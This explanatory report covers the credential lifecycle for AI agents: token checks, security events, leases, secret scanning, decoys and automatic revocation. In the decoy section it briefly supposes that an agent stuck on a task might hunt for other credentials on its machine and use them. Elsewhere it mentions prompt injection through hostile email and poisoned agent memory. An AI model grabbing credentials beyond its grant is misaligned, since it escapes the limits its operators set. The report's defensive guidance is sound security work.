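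The case for exceptions is that the operator often can't change the service. The company might depend on a particular language model, or on an old accounting system whose maker no longer updates it. If the security team simply bans static keys, employees may paste them into configuration files without telling anyone, or give the agent a person's password. An approved exception at least lets the company know that the key exists, and the company can record the terms:

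```
key:        model provider, mailbox agent
reason:     provider accepts only API keys
owner:      head of support engineering
storage:    vault, readable only by the broker
limits:     model calls only, $300 a month
new key:    every 30 days
review by:  31 March 2027
if missed:  broker stops using the key; owner deletes it
```

The owner has to be a particular person who can cancel the key and knows what will stop working when they do. The vault limits who can copy the key. The deadline matters because a static key doesn't expire on its own. A deadline with no consequence would probably change little, but if the company automatically cuts off an important agent, it may cause the outage people feared when they avoided replacing the key. The owner should therefore get several warnings and test the replacement before the deadline.

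A broker makes it easier to replace the key every 30 days, because the owner has only one program to update and test. The owner still needs a review date, because each new key is also a bearer credential.

The company should replace static keys wherever it controls the service or the service already supports OAuth, because keeping them there would mainly save some setup work. Keeping a static key is reasonable for an outside service that offers no alternative, if the key has narrow permissions and a spending cap. It is much harder to justify if the key can create other keys or read every customer's records. In that case, the company should put a component with narrower permissions between the agent and the service, or not connect the agent to the service at all.

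## How can a system check that a credential should still be accepted?

The company plans to review its model key on 31 March 2027, but a thief could copy the key long before then, or the mailbox project could end. Software can check a credential much more often than a person can review it. The most frequent checks are also the narrowest, and most can't show whether the agent still needs its access.

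| When | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At each request | The service verifies the token itself or asks the issuer about it | A local check misses revocations, and asking the issuer takes time |
| Between requests | The issuer tells the service when something changes | Both sides have to support the same standard |
| At each renewal | The issuer looks for evidence that the agent should keep its access | The evidence can be stale or misleading |
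| Every day or week, across the company | A scanner looks for stored secrets and tries them | Many secrets have no automatic test |

### Checking a token locally

Suppose the ticketing system accepts signed access tokens. The body of the mailbox agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com/",
  "sub": "mailbox-agent",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com/",
  "scope": "tickets.write",
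  "iat": 1798794000,
  "exp": 1798797600
}
```

The ticketing system can check the token without contacting anyone:

1. It verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which it downloaded earlier.
2. It checks that `iss` names an issuer it trusts.
3. It checks that `aud`, the audience, names the ticketing system.
4. It checks that the time in `exp` hasn't passed.
5. It checks that `scope` covers the request.

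The audience check stops a service that receives a token from using it at another service. Without it, a dishonest supplier could take the token an agent sends it and present that token to the ticketing system, if both trust the same issuer.

Local checks are fast and keep working when the issuer is down. But revoking a token doesn't change its contents, so a revoked token passes all five checks until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible if services only check tokens offline.

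### Asking the issuer

A service that needs to know about revocations can ask the issuer. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard way to do this. The ticketing system sends the agent's token to the authorization server, along with a credential of its own:

```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [the ticketing system's own token]
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

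token=[the token that the agent presented]
```

If the token is good, the reply gives its terms:

```
{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "mailbox-agent",
  "scope": "tickets.write",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com/",
  "exp": 1798797600
}
```

If the token has expired, the issuer has revoked it, or it never existed, the reply contains only `"active": false`. The issuer should leave out the reason so that it doesn't reveal more than the service needs. If the issuer can't determine the token's state, it should also answer `false`.

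The ticketing system needs its own credential because an attacker could otherwise submit guesses to the lookup service until a token came back as active. The company therefore has one more credential to protect. Richer also lets the server require tokens to arrive in the body of the request, not in its address, because servers often log addresses.

The model provider doesn't need this standard for its API keys, because it can look up each key in its own records.

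### How long to keep an answer

A lookup at every request can put a heavy load on the issuer. If 10,000 agents each make one call a second, the issuer has to answer 10,000 lookups a second. The service can reduce this by caching each answer, which means keeping it for a while and reusing it. If each agent uses one token and the service caches answers for 60 seconds, it looks up each token once a minute:

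```
10,000 tokens / 60 seconds = about 167 lookups a second
```

In exchange, a revoked token may work for up to 60 seconds more, because the service may have asked just before the revocation.

| Cache time | Lookups per second | Longest extra life of a revoked token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Almost none |
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 60 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 5 minutes |

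An extra minute matters more when the owner detects the theft quickly. The thief in METR's case had the key for about 21 days, so another minute would have made no practical difference. But if an automatic rule revokes a token ten seconds after its theft, a 60-second cache could account for most of the time the thief can use it. At 34 calls a second, the rate hrbrmstr's decoys recorded, a thief could make 2,040 calls in that minute.

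Caching also saves fewer lookups in some systems. If each agent calls only once every five minutes, a 60-second cache saves none, because every cached answer has expired by the next call. If an agent's calls rotate among 20 servers that each keep their own cache, the 167 lookups a second become about 3,333. Caching doesn't help with tokens that work only once.

Richer forbids caching an answer past the token's expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive systems not cache at all. A service could also use cached answers only for its less sensitive requests. For example, the ticketing system might use a cached answer when the agent opens a ticket, but check with the issuer again before it exports every customer's records.

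A faulty cache can give an agent more access than the issuer allowed. Vulners' *Possible bypass of token claim validation when OAuth2 Introspection caching is enabled* describes software that checked a token for one permission, cached the result, then accepted the same token for a request that required a different permission. The software should have cached the token's terms and checked each new request against them.

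The service also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. If it refuses every request, an outage at the issuer stops all the agents. If it accepts them, an attacker who can block the lookups can keep using a revoked token. METR's dashboard had the same weakness. A cache gives the issuer a little time to recover, but only for tokens the service has recently looked up.

Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay from a lookup is usually worth accepting so that tokens can be revoked quickly. The delay grows when one agent has passed authority to another, because the service may need to check every grant in the delegation chain. If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds, a chain of four grants takes 80. They also mention a cryptographic accumulator, a published value that represents all the tokens still in force. Each token comes with evidence that it is included, and that evidence becomes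 invalid after the issuer removes the token. This would avoid a separate lookup for each grant, but they warn that the cryptography is complex to manage.

### Security events between requests

With introspection, services query the issuer about thousands of tokens even though very few have changed. The issuer can instead notify services when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems exchange these messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what many of them mean. The sender is called the "transmitter", the recipient is the "receiver", and the connection between them is a "stream".

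*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. One signals that a session (a period of access that began with a login) has ended. Others signal that a credential has changed, that a device no longer meets the company's rules, or that the risk attached to a user has risen or fallen.

Suppose the company's identity provider issues the mailbox agent's tokens for the ticketing system, and the agent received a one-hour token at 9:00. An event could stop that token as follows:

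1. At 9:20, monitoring software detects requests in the agent's name from two distant regions within a few minutes.
2. A rule at the identity provider revokes the agent's session.
3. The identity provider writes an event, signs it, and sends it to the ticketing system.
4. The ticketing system verifies the signature and checks that it is the intended audience.
5. The ticketing system makes a note to refuse any token that the agent received before 9:20.
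6. The next request with the 9:00 token fails, although the token doesn't expire until 10:00.

The body of the event would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example.com/",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com/caep",
  "iat": [time at which the issuer created this message],
  "jti": "24c63fb56e5a2d77a6b512616ca9fa24",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://idp.example.com/",
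    "sub": "mailbox-agent"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": [time of the revocation],
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Access attempt from multiple regions" }
    }
  }
}
```

CAEP defines the message but leaves step 5 to the receiver. The ticketing system could delete its note after 10:00, because every token issued before the revocation will have expired by then. This keeps its list of notes short. If the company investigates and lets the agent back in, the agent's new tokens work because it received them after 9:20.

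The signature matters because anyone who could forge events could shut down the company's agents. An attacker who controls the identity provider could also cut off every agent, or withhold the event that would have stopped a thief.

Events can arrive late. In a sample message from Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, the issuer creates the event 168 seconds after the revocation. The numbers are only illustrative, but a delay that long would be worse than a 60-second cache. The ticketing system can also poll for new events. If it polls once a minute, it may receive a revocation about as late as with a 60-second cache, but it sends one request a minute for all 10,000 agents instead of 10,000 lookups.

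A receiver that gets no events can't tell whether nothing has happened or the stream has broken. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that sets minimum requirements for products to work together, requires transmitters to send a test event whenever a receiver asks for one. The ticketing system could ask every few minutes and go back to introspection if no test event arrives. Short token lifetimes also help, because a missed event matters only until the token expires.

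CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. Its list of credential types includes passwords and certificates. The company could announce that it has revoked the agent's ticketing certificate and identify the certificate by its serial number. API keys are not on the list, but a transmitter and receiver can use CAEP for them if they first agree on a name for that type.

It may also be hard to cut off many users at once. The OpenID Foundation's *WG Meeting* (2026) lists a question from a conference audience about how to sign out a whole organization, since events such as session-revoked focus on one user. A vendor in Drift's position may need to end access for all its customers within minutes.

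### How far the event standards have got

The OpenID Foundation, the standards body that publishes the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP, approved both as final on 2 September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group* page). In its announcement, the Foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that had already adopted the protocols (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

The interoperability profile is still a draft. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened a 60-day review on 27 July 2026. After feedback, the working group decided on 15 September to revise the draft and restart the review. As of 29 November, the notice gave no new dates.

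Several companies have shown that their products can exchange events. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports on a test at a conference in October 2025. The Foundation counts eight organizations, but its results list eight products from seven companies: Google, IBM, Jamf, Okta, Omnissa, SailPoint and SGNL, which entered two. A few weeks earlier, Google had built only a receiver and was looking for partners for a closed beta, according to the Foundation's *Meeting notes* (2025).

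A successful test doesn't show how many customers use these products, or whether they use them for agents. Most of the companies in the test sell software for managing identities or devices. An operator would have to find out whether each service its agent calls accepts events, and what it does with them. For the mailbox agent, the ticketing system is the easiest place to start, because the company controls both ends of the stream.

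### Renewal that depends on evidence

Introspection and security events can show that a credential is no longer valid, but only after a person or an automated rule has revoked it. If the company ends the mailbox project and forgets about the agent, introspection will keep showing the credential as valid, and no security event will be sent. A lease avoids this by giving the agent access for a limited time, which the issuer extends only if there is fresh evidence that the agent should continue.

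Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a simple version in which tokens last about five minutes and renewal fails if somebody has revoked the agent's access. This still depends on a revocation. A stricter issuer could also require some positive evidence at each renewal:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A live owner | Somebody is still responsible for the agent | That the owner knows what the agent is doing |
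| An open task | The reason for the access still exists | That the agent's requests serve the task |
| Unchanged software and tools | Nobody has altered the approved files or settings | That the agent will behave as it did before |
| Normal behaviour | The agent's activity resembles its past activity | That a careful thief isn't using its access |

The staff directory can show that the support manager still works for the company, but not that she remembers the agent. The issuer could ask her every few months to confirm that she still wants the agent. If it asked every day, she would probably approve without thinking, as people do when they get too many consent requests.

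An open task is good evidence only if the agent can't create it. The mailbox agent's job is to open tickets, so if its lease depended on an open ticket, it could keep its own access indefinitely, even by accident. The evidence should come from a project record that the agent can't change. Even then, somebody has to close the project when the work ends. The record also doesn't cover individual requests, and checking automatically that an agent's actions keep matching its goals is among the unsolved problems South lists.

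The issuer can check the software by comparing hashes of the agent's program, standing instructions and list of tools with those of the versions the company approved. This would catch a new tool added without permission. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can steal an agent's credentials or abuse its tools without changing the underlying model. A hostile email can also redirect the mailbox agent without changing any file on its disk. If an outside provider hosts the model, the provider might change it without changing anything the company can hash.

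Matching files also don't prove that the company is running them. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents are easy to copy, and that one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. A thief's exact copy would have the same hashes as the original. The issuer therefore also needs proof of where the program is running, which workload identity can provide.

Behaviour is the only evidence on the list that reflects what the agent does. If the mailbox agent normally makes 200 calls a day and then makes 20,000, the issuer has a good reason not to renew. But if a thief makes 50 extra calls a day, the issuer could mistake them for a busy week in the support department. The evidence is even weaker if an organization's normal use is as uneven as METR's.

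The company could write the conditions down as a policy:

```
agent:      mailbox agent
lease:      1 hour
owner:      in the staff directory; check every 24 hours
            has confirmed the agent within the last 90 days
task:       support-mailbox project is open; check at each renewal
software:   program, instructions and tools match the approved versions;
            check at each renewal
behaviour:  fewer than 600 calls in the last 24 hours
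otherwise:  issue no new token
```

How recently the system checked its evidence can matter more than how long a token lasts. If the directory is checked every 24 hours and the manager leaves the company just after a check, the agent could receive a new one-hour token just before the next check and keep its access for up to 25 hours. Five-minute tokens would reduce this only to 24 hours and 5 minutes, while checking the directory every hour would reduce it to 2 hours. Any of these limits is much better than a refresh token with no end date.

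Each condition also adds a way for a legitimate renewal to fail. Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence is unavailable when it should be present once in 10,000 renewals, perhaps because the staff directory is briefly down. An agent that renews every hour would have about a 25% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a 30-day task. Retrying before the old token expires would prevent some of these refusals.

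A lease also requires the issuer to know which agent is asking. Only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, according to a figure Otsuka and colleagues cite. When several agents share a key, the issuer can't refuse one without refusing them all, so one agent that still has an active owner could preserve access for nine abandoned agents.

### Testing secrets that turn up

A company can check a credential at each request or renewal only if the credential passes through a system it controls. It may also have forgotten keys in old code, chats and configuration files. Secret scanners search for these keys and try them to see which still work.

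A scanner first has to recognize the secret. Many providers give their keys a fixed prefix or a checksum, so the scanner can tell which provider to ask. It then makes a test call, preferably one that only asks the service to identify the caller. For a provider with such a call, it might look like this:

```
GET /v1/me HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer [the key that the scanner found]
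```

The scanner has to interpret the reply carefully:

| Reply | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| 200, with the account's name | The key works |
| 401, unauthorized | The service doesn't accept the key |
| 403, forbidden | The key may be valid but lack permission for this call |
| 429, too many requests, or no reply | Unknown, so the scanner should try again later |

The test call should read nothing sensitive, because the scanner doesn't need the data and may not be authorized to read it. A key in the company's code could belong to a customer or a contractor. Testing that key by downloading a few emails would mean reading someone's mail without permission, and the messages might end up in the scanner's logs. The call should also change nothing and cost nothing, so sending a message or running a language model would be a poor test.

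Testing a credential by using it isn't always safe. If the mail provider rotates refresh tokens, a scanner that exchanged the mailbox agent's token would set off a false theft alarm at the agent's next renewal. Introspection avoids this because it can check a refresh token without using it up, but the scanner would need the issuer's permission.

An owner with a long list of exposed credentials can use test calls to find the ones that still work and deal with those first. GitGuardian found 80,000 credentials on companies' code and software package servers that were accidentally open to the internet, and about 10,000 of them worked.

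A failed test doesn't prove that a secret is harmless, though. A key may work only from the company's own network, so a scanner outside it would be refused but a thief inside it would not. A key can also gain new access after the test, as the Google keys did when their owners enabled Gemini.

### Secrets that no test covers

Many secrets have no automatic test. GitGuardian calculates that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they deal only with those that a test has confirmed. The figure comes from unresolved incidents among business customers on its US platform. "Critical" means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on GitGuardian's risk scale, which is based partly on the secret's type, age and location.

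Part of the reason is the number of services. GitGuardian has seen keys from more than 1,270 providers, and each provider needs its own test, which can break when the provider changes its interface. Other secrets, such as passwords in settings files, may have no recognizable format, and the file may not identify the system that accepts them. The scanner may also be unable to reach an internal system.

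Of 1.3 million secrets that GitGuardian can't test, it classes 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk. The remaining 93% or so rank lower, so a company that treated every untestable secret as an emergency would waste a lot of time. GitGuardian also says that about 10% of working secrets have little impact, for example because they open only a test system.

GitGuardian uses its own scoring to decide what counts as critical, and it benefits from a high figure. The share could be quite different with another company's scores or customers. Whatever the share is, a scanner that lacks a test for a service can't check whether that service's keys still work.

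A scanner can sometimes learn about a secret without trying it. GitGuardian and Google compared about a million leaked private keys with public logs of the certificates that browsers trust. They matched 4.5% of the keys to certificates, 2,600 of which were still valid in September 2025. They didn't need to log in anywhere, because each certificate contains the public key that corresponds to the private key. This method wouldn't find the mailbox agent's ticketing certificate, which comes from the company's own certificate authority and so wouldn't normally appear in those logs.

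### Protecting the validator

The program that runs these tests, the validator, can read every secret it tests. If it keeps the secrets to retest them the next week, it builds a sorted list of the company's working keys, much like the one Google found on the criminals' server. A thief who broke into the validator could take those keys without searching the company's code.

GitGuardian found a similar concentration of risk at Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers. A single flaw in how the platform built software exposed a token with far too many permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the API keys of thousands of customers. A validator with access to every secret would have the same weakness.

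A company can reduce the risk if its validator stores only each secret's location, a keyed hash of the secret, and the result of the last test. The validator then has to read the secret from its original location before each test, but a thief who copies the validator's database gets no working keys. The company can also run a separate validator for each department, so that no single validator can read every department's secrets.

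The company may not need to read the secrets to check credentials it already knows about. Many issuers can list the keys on an account by name, with the date each was created and sometimes the date it was last used. If the list shows a model key that nobody has used for six months, the company can ask the key's owner about it.

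## When should a credential be revoked automatically?

An owner warned about a leaked or forgotten key may do nothing. Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*, citing a report from early 2023, says that project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google tried to contact them. Automatic revocation doesn't have to wait for the owner, but it will sometimes cut off an agent that is working properly. Whether to use it depends on how certain it is that the access should end and how much harm a mistake would do.

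### Triggers from most to least certain

Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including a finished task, a leaked credential, a changed model and abnormal calls. The table ranks six triggers, including two that come from decoys and token rotation:

| Trigger | What it shows | Common innocent cause | What a machine should do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret found in public | Anyone could have copied it | It is a sample, or a key meant to be public | Revoke it once the issuer confirms that it is real |
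| Decoy credential used | Somebody read the place where the decoy was | The company's own scanner tried it | Suspend the credentials stored beside it |
| Task ended | The reason for the access has gone | Somebody closed the wrong project | Let current work finish, then revoke |
| Old refresh token replayed | Two parties may hold the token | A network reply got lost | Allow a short grace period, then revoke |
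| Tool or model changed | The approval no longer matches the agent | A routine update | Block the new tool or cut permissions until a review |
| Unusual behaviour | The agent is doing something new | A busy week | Limit the rate and call a person |

A secret exposed in public is the best case for automatic revocation because thieves constantly search public code and the issuer can look the string up in its own records. The exception is a key that was never secret, such as the older Google keys that websites publish to use Maps. Automatically revoking every such key found on a web page would have broken the maps on many websites. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) explains that Google has since introduced a separate type of key for Gemini, which Google says comes with fast enforcement against leaks.

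Revoking keys found in public code also misses some thefts. METR's thief never needed to publish the stolen key, so a search would not have found it.

### Decoys

A decoy credential looks real but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The company might put a fake cloud key in the same configuration file as the mailbox agent's refresh token. If somebody tries the fake key, the company knows somebody has read the file and should assume they copied the refresh token too.

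Decoy keys work best against thieves who act quickly. In hrbrmstr's experiment, thieves tried some of the decoys within ten seconds, and each attempt triggered an alert. As hrbrmstr points out, replacing keys every night would have left such a thief with a working credential for most of a day. But an alert is useful against a thief this fast only if a machine responds to it, because a person would need several minutes just to read it and find the right agent.

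The alert may not show where the theft happened. In one of hrbrmstr's cases, the requests came from different machines than those used to steal the keys. The company should give every agent its own decoy, so that it can tell from the decoy which file the key was stolen from. It also has to configure its secret scanner to skip the decoys, since a scanner that tests every key it finds would set off the alarm.

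The AI agent may also have tried the decoy credential itself. An agent that is stuck on a task might look for other credentials on the machine and use whatever it finds. Suspending the agent is still the right response, even though no thief is involved.

A thief who takes only the real key never triggers the decoy, so silence proves nothing.

### Finished tasks, replays and changes

The end of a task is nearly conclusive evidence that the agent's access should end too, provided the project record is right. An automated system should first stop the agent from starting new work, give it perhaps ten minutes to finish the ticket it is writing, and then revoke its credentials. A long period without use is weaker evidence that access should end. According to Truffle Security, Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026 as part of its changes to Gemini.

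Replay of an old refresh token can be weak evidence of theft, because an agent may resend the old token when the network loses the server's reply. If one reply in 10,000 gets lost, a company with 10,000 agents that renew every hour would get about 24 false alarms a day. A 30-second grace period would remove most of them if the agents retry quickly. The server can also check whether the replay came from the agent's usual address. If it didn't, automatic revocation is much easier to justify.

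A changed tool or model calls for a different response because nobody has necessarily stolen anything. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the company reapprove an agent, or narrow its permissions, when it gains a tool, when a tool's description changes, or when it starts passing work to other agents. The company can automate this by blocking only the new or changed tool and letting the agent keep using the others. If the model has changed, the company could limit the agent to read-only access until somebody has rerun its tests. Revoking every credential at each model update would stop the agent too often, and its owner would probably turn the rule off.

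Surapani and colleagues also list detected prompt injection and poisoned memory, where an attacker has planted instructions in what the agent stores between tasks. Replacing the credentials does little in these cases, because the agent would receive the new ones, read the same planted instructions and keep misusing its access. The company has to stop the agent itself until somebody has cleaned its memory.

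### Ten false alarms for every theft

Unusual behaviour is the weakest of the six triggers, mainly because thefts are rare compared with the number of agents that a detector watches. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and a thief compromises one of them each day. A detector checks every agent once a day. It catches 99% of the compromised agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

```
real alarms:    1 x 0.99       = 0.99 a day
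false alarms:   9,999 x 0.001  = about 10 a day

chance that an alarm is real   = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10)
                               = about 9%
```

So there are about ten false alarms for each real one, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any single agent. If thieves compromised one agent a month instead, there would be about 300. Checking more often can also increase the number of false alarms. A detector that checked every hour and made independent mistakes at the same rate would produce about 240 a day.

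A team that gets ten false alarms a day may start to ignore all alarms, much as METR's staff had got used to odd error messages. Revoking credentials automatically at every alarm would interrupt healthy agents about 3,650 times a year.

The company could require a second signal before it revokes anything. Suppose the second signal, such as a request from an unfamiliar address, appears in 80% of real thefts and 1% of normal days. The results over a year would be:

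| Rule for revoking | Thefts caught | Thefts missed | Healthy agents interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 361 | 4 | 3,650 |
| Both signals, if their false alarms are independent | 289 | 76 | 36 |
| Both signals, if the second also appears in 30% of the detector's false alarms | 289 | 76 | 1,095 |
| Either signal | 364 | 1 | 40,100 |

If the signals are independent, requiring both removes 99% of the false alarms, and about 89% of the remaining alarms are real, but the company misses 72 more thefts a year. I expect the third row to be more realistic, because the same innocent event often causes both signals. For example, if the company moves its agents to a new cloud region, their addresses change and their error rates may rise on the same day. A second signal is most useful when it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as the use of a decoy, which has little to do with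 how busy the support department is.

Waiting for the second signal also gives a thief more time to use the credential. If the signal arrives ten minutes after the first, a thief making 34 calls a second can make another 20,400 calls. Ten minutes is long enough to copy the support manager's whole mailbox.

### When it is worth acting on a weak signal

A machine can reasonably act on an alarm that is probably false if acting costs little. Roughly, it should act when:

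```
chance the alarm is real  x  loss prevented by acting now
      is greater than
chance the alarm is false x  cost of the interruption
```

With the detector above, the loss prevented has to be at least ten times the cost of an interruption. Suppose a person needs two hours to review an alarm, and stopping an agent for those two hours costs $300. If a thief spends $1,715 an hour, the rate in the Mexican company's case, acting at once prevents a loss of $3,430:

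```
acting prevents, on average:   0.09 x $3,430 = about $309
acting costs, on average:      0.91 x $300   = about $273
```

Stopping the agent is barely worth it. If the system could instead slow the agent down at a cost of $10, the decision would be easy. At night, nobody may look at the alarm for eight hours, which raises both the expected loss from leaving the credential active and the cost of stopping the agent. The lack of staff is therefore not by itself a reason to revoke more readily.

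### Limit, cut, suspend or revoke

The machine can match its response to the strength of the evidence:

| Response | Example for the mailbox agent | What a thief can still do | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | 20 calls an hour | Make a few damaging calls | Tickets open late |
| Cut permissions | Read today's mail, but search nothing older | Read today's mail | Some tasks fail |
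| Suspend | Refuse the agent's credentials until a review | Nothing, if every service enforces it | The agent stops until somebody restores it |
| Revoke | Cancel the credentials permanently | Nothing, once every service knows | Somebody has to issue new ones, and the manager may have to consent again |

The mailbox agent normally makes 200 calls a day, or about eight an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour would seldom affect it. The limit would reduce a thief's 122,400 calls an hour to 20. If the credential can create an administrator's key, the automated system should remove that permission at the first sign of trouble.

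Where the company enforces a response affects which threats it stops. If a broker holds the model key, the company can suspend a hijacked agent by telling the broker to refuse its requests. But a thief who has copied the real key from somewhere else can call the provider directly, without going through the broker. The company then needs the provider to suspend or cancel the key, and some providers may offer only deletion.

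The company could write its rules like this:

```
secret found in public       revoke at once; switch to the standby key
decoy used                   suspend at once; call the owner
task ended                   finish current work for 10 minutes; revoke
old refresh token replayed
   from the usual address    accept for 30 seconds; then revoke
   from another address      revoke at once
new tool                     block the tool until the owner approves it
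unusual behaviour
   alone                     limit to 20 calls an hour; ask the owner
   with a second signal      suspend; call the owner
```

### Four lifecycle states

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. For the mailbox agent, these could work as follows:

| State | What the agent can do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
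| Registered | Nothing yet | The company has recorded the owner, purpose and tools, but not started the agent |
| Active | Get and use credentials | The support project is running |
| Suspended | Nothing for now | An alarm has gone off and somebody is investigating |
| Retired | Nothing again | The project has ended |

A company can revoke a single credential without changing the agent's state. If somebody accidentally publishes the model key, the company cancels that key and issues another, and the agent stays active. If an attacker has taken control of the agent through a hostile email, the company suspends the agent, and every credential the agent holds should stop working.

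Suspension keeps the agent's record, settings and history, so the owner can reactivate the agent without rebuilding it if the alarm was false. If the alarm was real, investigators need the record to find out which requests the agent made, who owned it and what it was allowed to do. Surapani and colleagues separate revocation from deletion for this reason. A company that deletes the mailbox agent during an incident might have logged requests from an identity that no longer exists. The company should therefore keep an agent's record even after retiring it, and should not give its name to a new agent.

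### How GitHub passes leaked secrets to issuers

GitHub looks for secrets in public code and in public packages on npm, and also in places such as issues, discussions and wikis. It works with companies that issue credentials, which it calls partners. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* describes the process:

1. The issuer gives GitHub a pattern that matches its keys. GitHub recommends a unique prefix, a long random string and a 32-bit checksum.
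2. GitHub finds a match and sends it to the issuer in a signed message.
3. The issuer verifies the signature, so that nobody else can send false reports in GitHub's name.
4. The issuer cancels the secret and tells the owner, if it has chosen to do so.

The message is short:

```
[
  {
    "token": "NMIfyYncKcRALEXAMPLE",
    "type": "mycompany_api_token",
    "url": "https://github.com/octocat/Hello-World/blob/.../foo/bar.txt",
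    "source": "content"
  }
]
```

A random string that looks like a key has only about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the checksum. Issuers can tell GitHub which reports were false. GitHub advises issuers to treat every secret it reports as public and compromised.

According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the issuer decides whether to revoke a reported secret, issue a new one or contact the owner, depending on the risk. If a service needs two credentials together, GitHub reports them only when it finds both in the same file. This avoids many reports of harmless leaks, but a thief who finds the two credentials in separate files can still combine them.

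Issuers respond to these reports differently. Anthropic automatically deactivates any Claude key that GitHub finds in public code, according to its *API Key Best Practices*. Resend, which sends email for applications, also disables keys at once. Unkey, which manages API keys for developers, verifies GitHub's signature and looks up the key, then emails the team but leaves the key working. Paddle, a payments company, emails the account's owner and may revoke the key, depending on how severe the exposure is.

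Emailing the owner instead of revoking the key automatically, as Unkey does, avoids outages, but judging by Google's 42% figure, many owners won't act on the email. Automatic revocation seems the better default for a key in public code.

### Letting strangers report a token

GitHub also issues tokens of its own, and it lets anyone cancel one they have found. GitHub's *Revocation* documents an interface that takes up to 1,000 tokens in one request and needs no login. In fact, it rejects requests from users who have logged in. A report looks roughly like this:

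```
POST /credentials/revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"credentials": ["[the exposed token]"]}
```

The reporter has to send the token itself as proof of possession, so somebody who knows only the name of the company's agent can't use the interface to stop it. Guessing the token is hopeless too, because it is a long random string and GitHub allows only 60 requests an hour, which can hold 60,000 guesses in total.

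In March 2026 GitHub (2026) extended the interface from personal access tokens to the tokens that applications receive, including refresh tokens from GitHub Apps. This matters because agents often connect through such applications. When a token is revoked, the owner gets an email and an entry in their security log, and nobody, including GitHub, can reactivate it.

A public interface like this lets outsiders stop leaks that the owner hasn't noticed. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project that could use it, by the security researcher Silas Cutler, which scans the internet for exposed API keys and reports them.

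### Quarantined and disabled keys

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, leaves an exposed key in place but restricts its user by attaching a policy that denies certain actions. AWS does this automatically for keys found in public code on GitHub (Clark, 2024, *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*). The current policy, last edited in March 2026, denies actions such as starting machines, creating users and keys, reading stored files and calling language models. It also denies changes to the code of small cloud programs, the method the intruder in Sysdig's case used to become an administrator.

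AWS says the policy aims to limit fraudulent charges without affecting existing resources. A website on a machine that is already running may keep working, but an AI agent that calls a model through AWS and reads its instructions from stored files would stop almost completely. A program that rotates its own key would also fail, because the policy stops the user from creating or deleting keys.

The policy still doesn't deny reading from AWS's databases or its store of secrets, so a thief whose key has those permissions could keep using them. Clark, whose company sells cloud security, noted in 2024, shortly after AWS had added about 29 actions to the policy, that it restricted only a limited set. An owner should still replace the key, and the quarantine gives them extra time to do so.

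*Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024) announced that from 16 June 2024 Google would by default disable service account keys that it detects in public. Customers can instead choose a setting called `WAIT_FOR_ABUSE`, under which Google notifies them and normally leaves the key active until somebody misuses it in a way that harms Google's cloud. Google offers this choice because disabling a key might stop a customer's production systems, but Liu and Martucci call it less secure.

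A model key should be revoked as soon as it is found exposed, without waiting for abuse, because abuse can cost tens of thousands of dollars before anyone intervenes. OpenAI immediately disables any key it finds on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

| Issuer | Who can trigger the action | What happens to the credential | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for its own tokens | Anyone who has the token | Permanent revocation | Email and security log entry |
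| AWS | AWS; the owner can also attach the policy | Fewer permissions | Support case |
| Google, for service account keys | Google, unless the customer opts out | Disabled | Notice to project owners and security contacts |
| Anthropic | A report from GitHub | Deactivated | Email |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, when it finds a public key | Disabled | Not stated |
| Resend | A report from GitHub | Disabled | Email to all administrators, with a link to the leak |
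| Unkey | A report from GitHub | No change | Email to every team member, with a link to the leak |

An owner who is notified of a revocation is less likely to mistake it for a technical fault. In *API key disappeared from my account*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, an apparent OpenAI employee wrote that the company disabled leaked keys but did not always email the owner. Users replied that an unexplained revocation could cause an outage at a bad moment, and that an email would have saved them a lot of time. OpenAI's practice may have changed since then.

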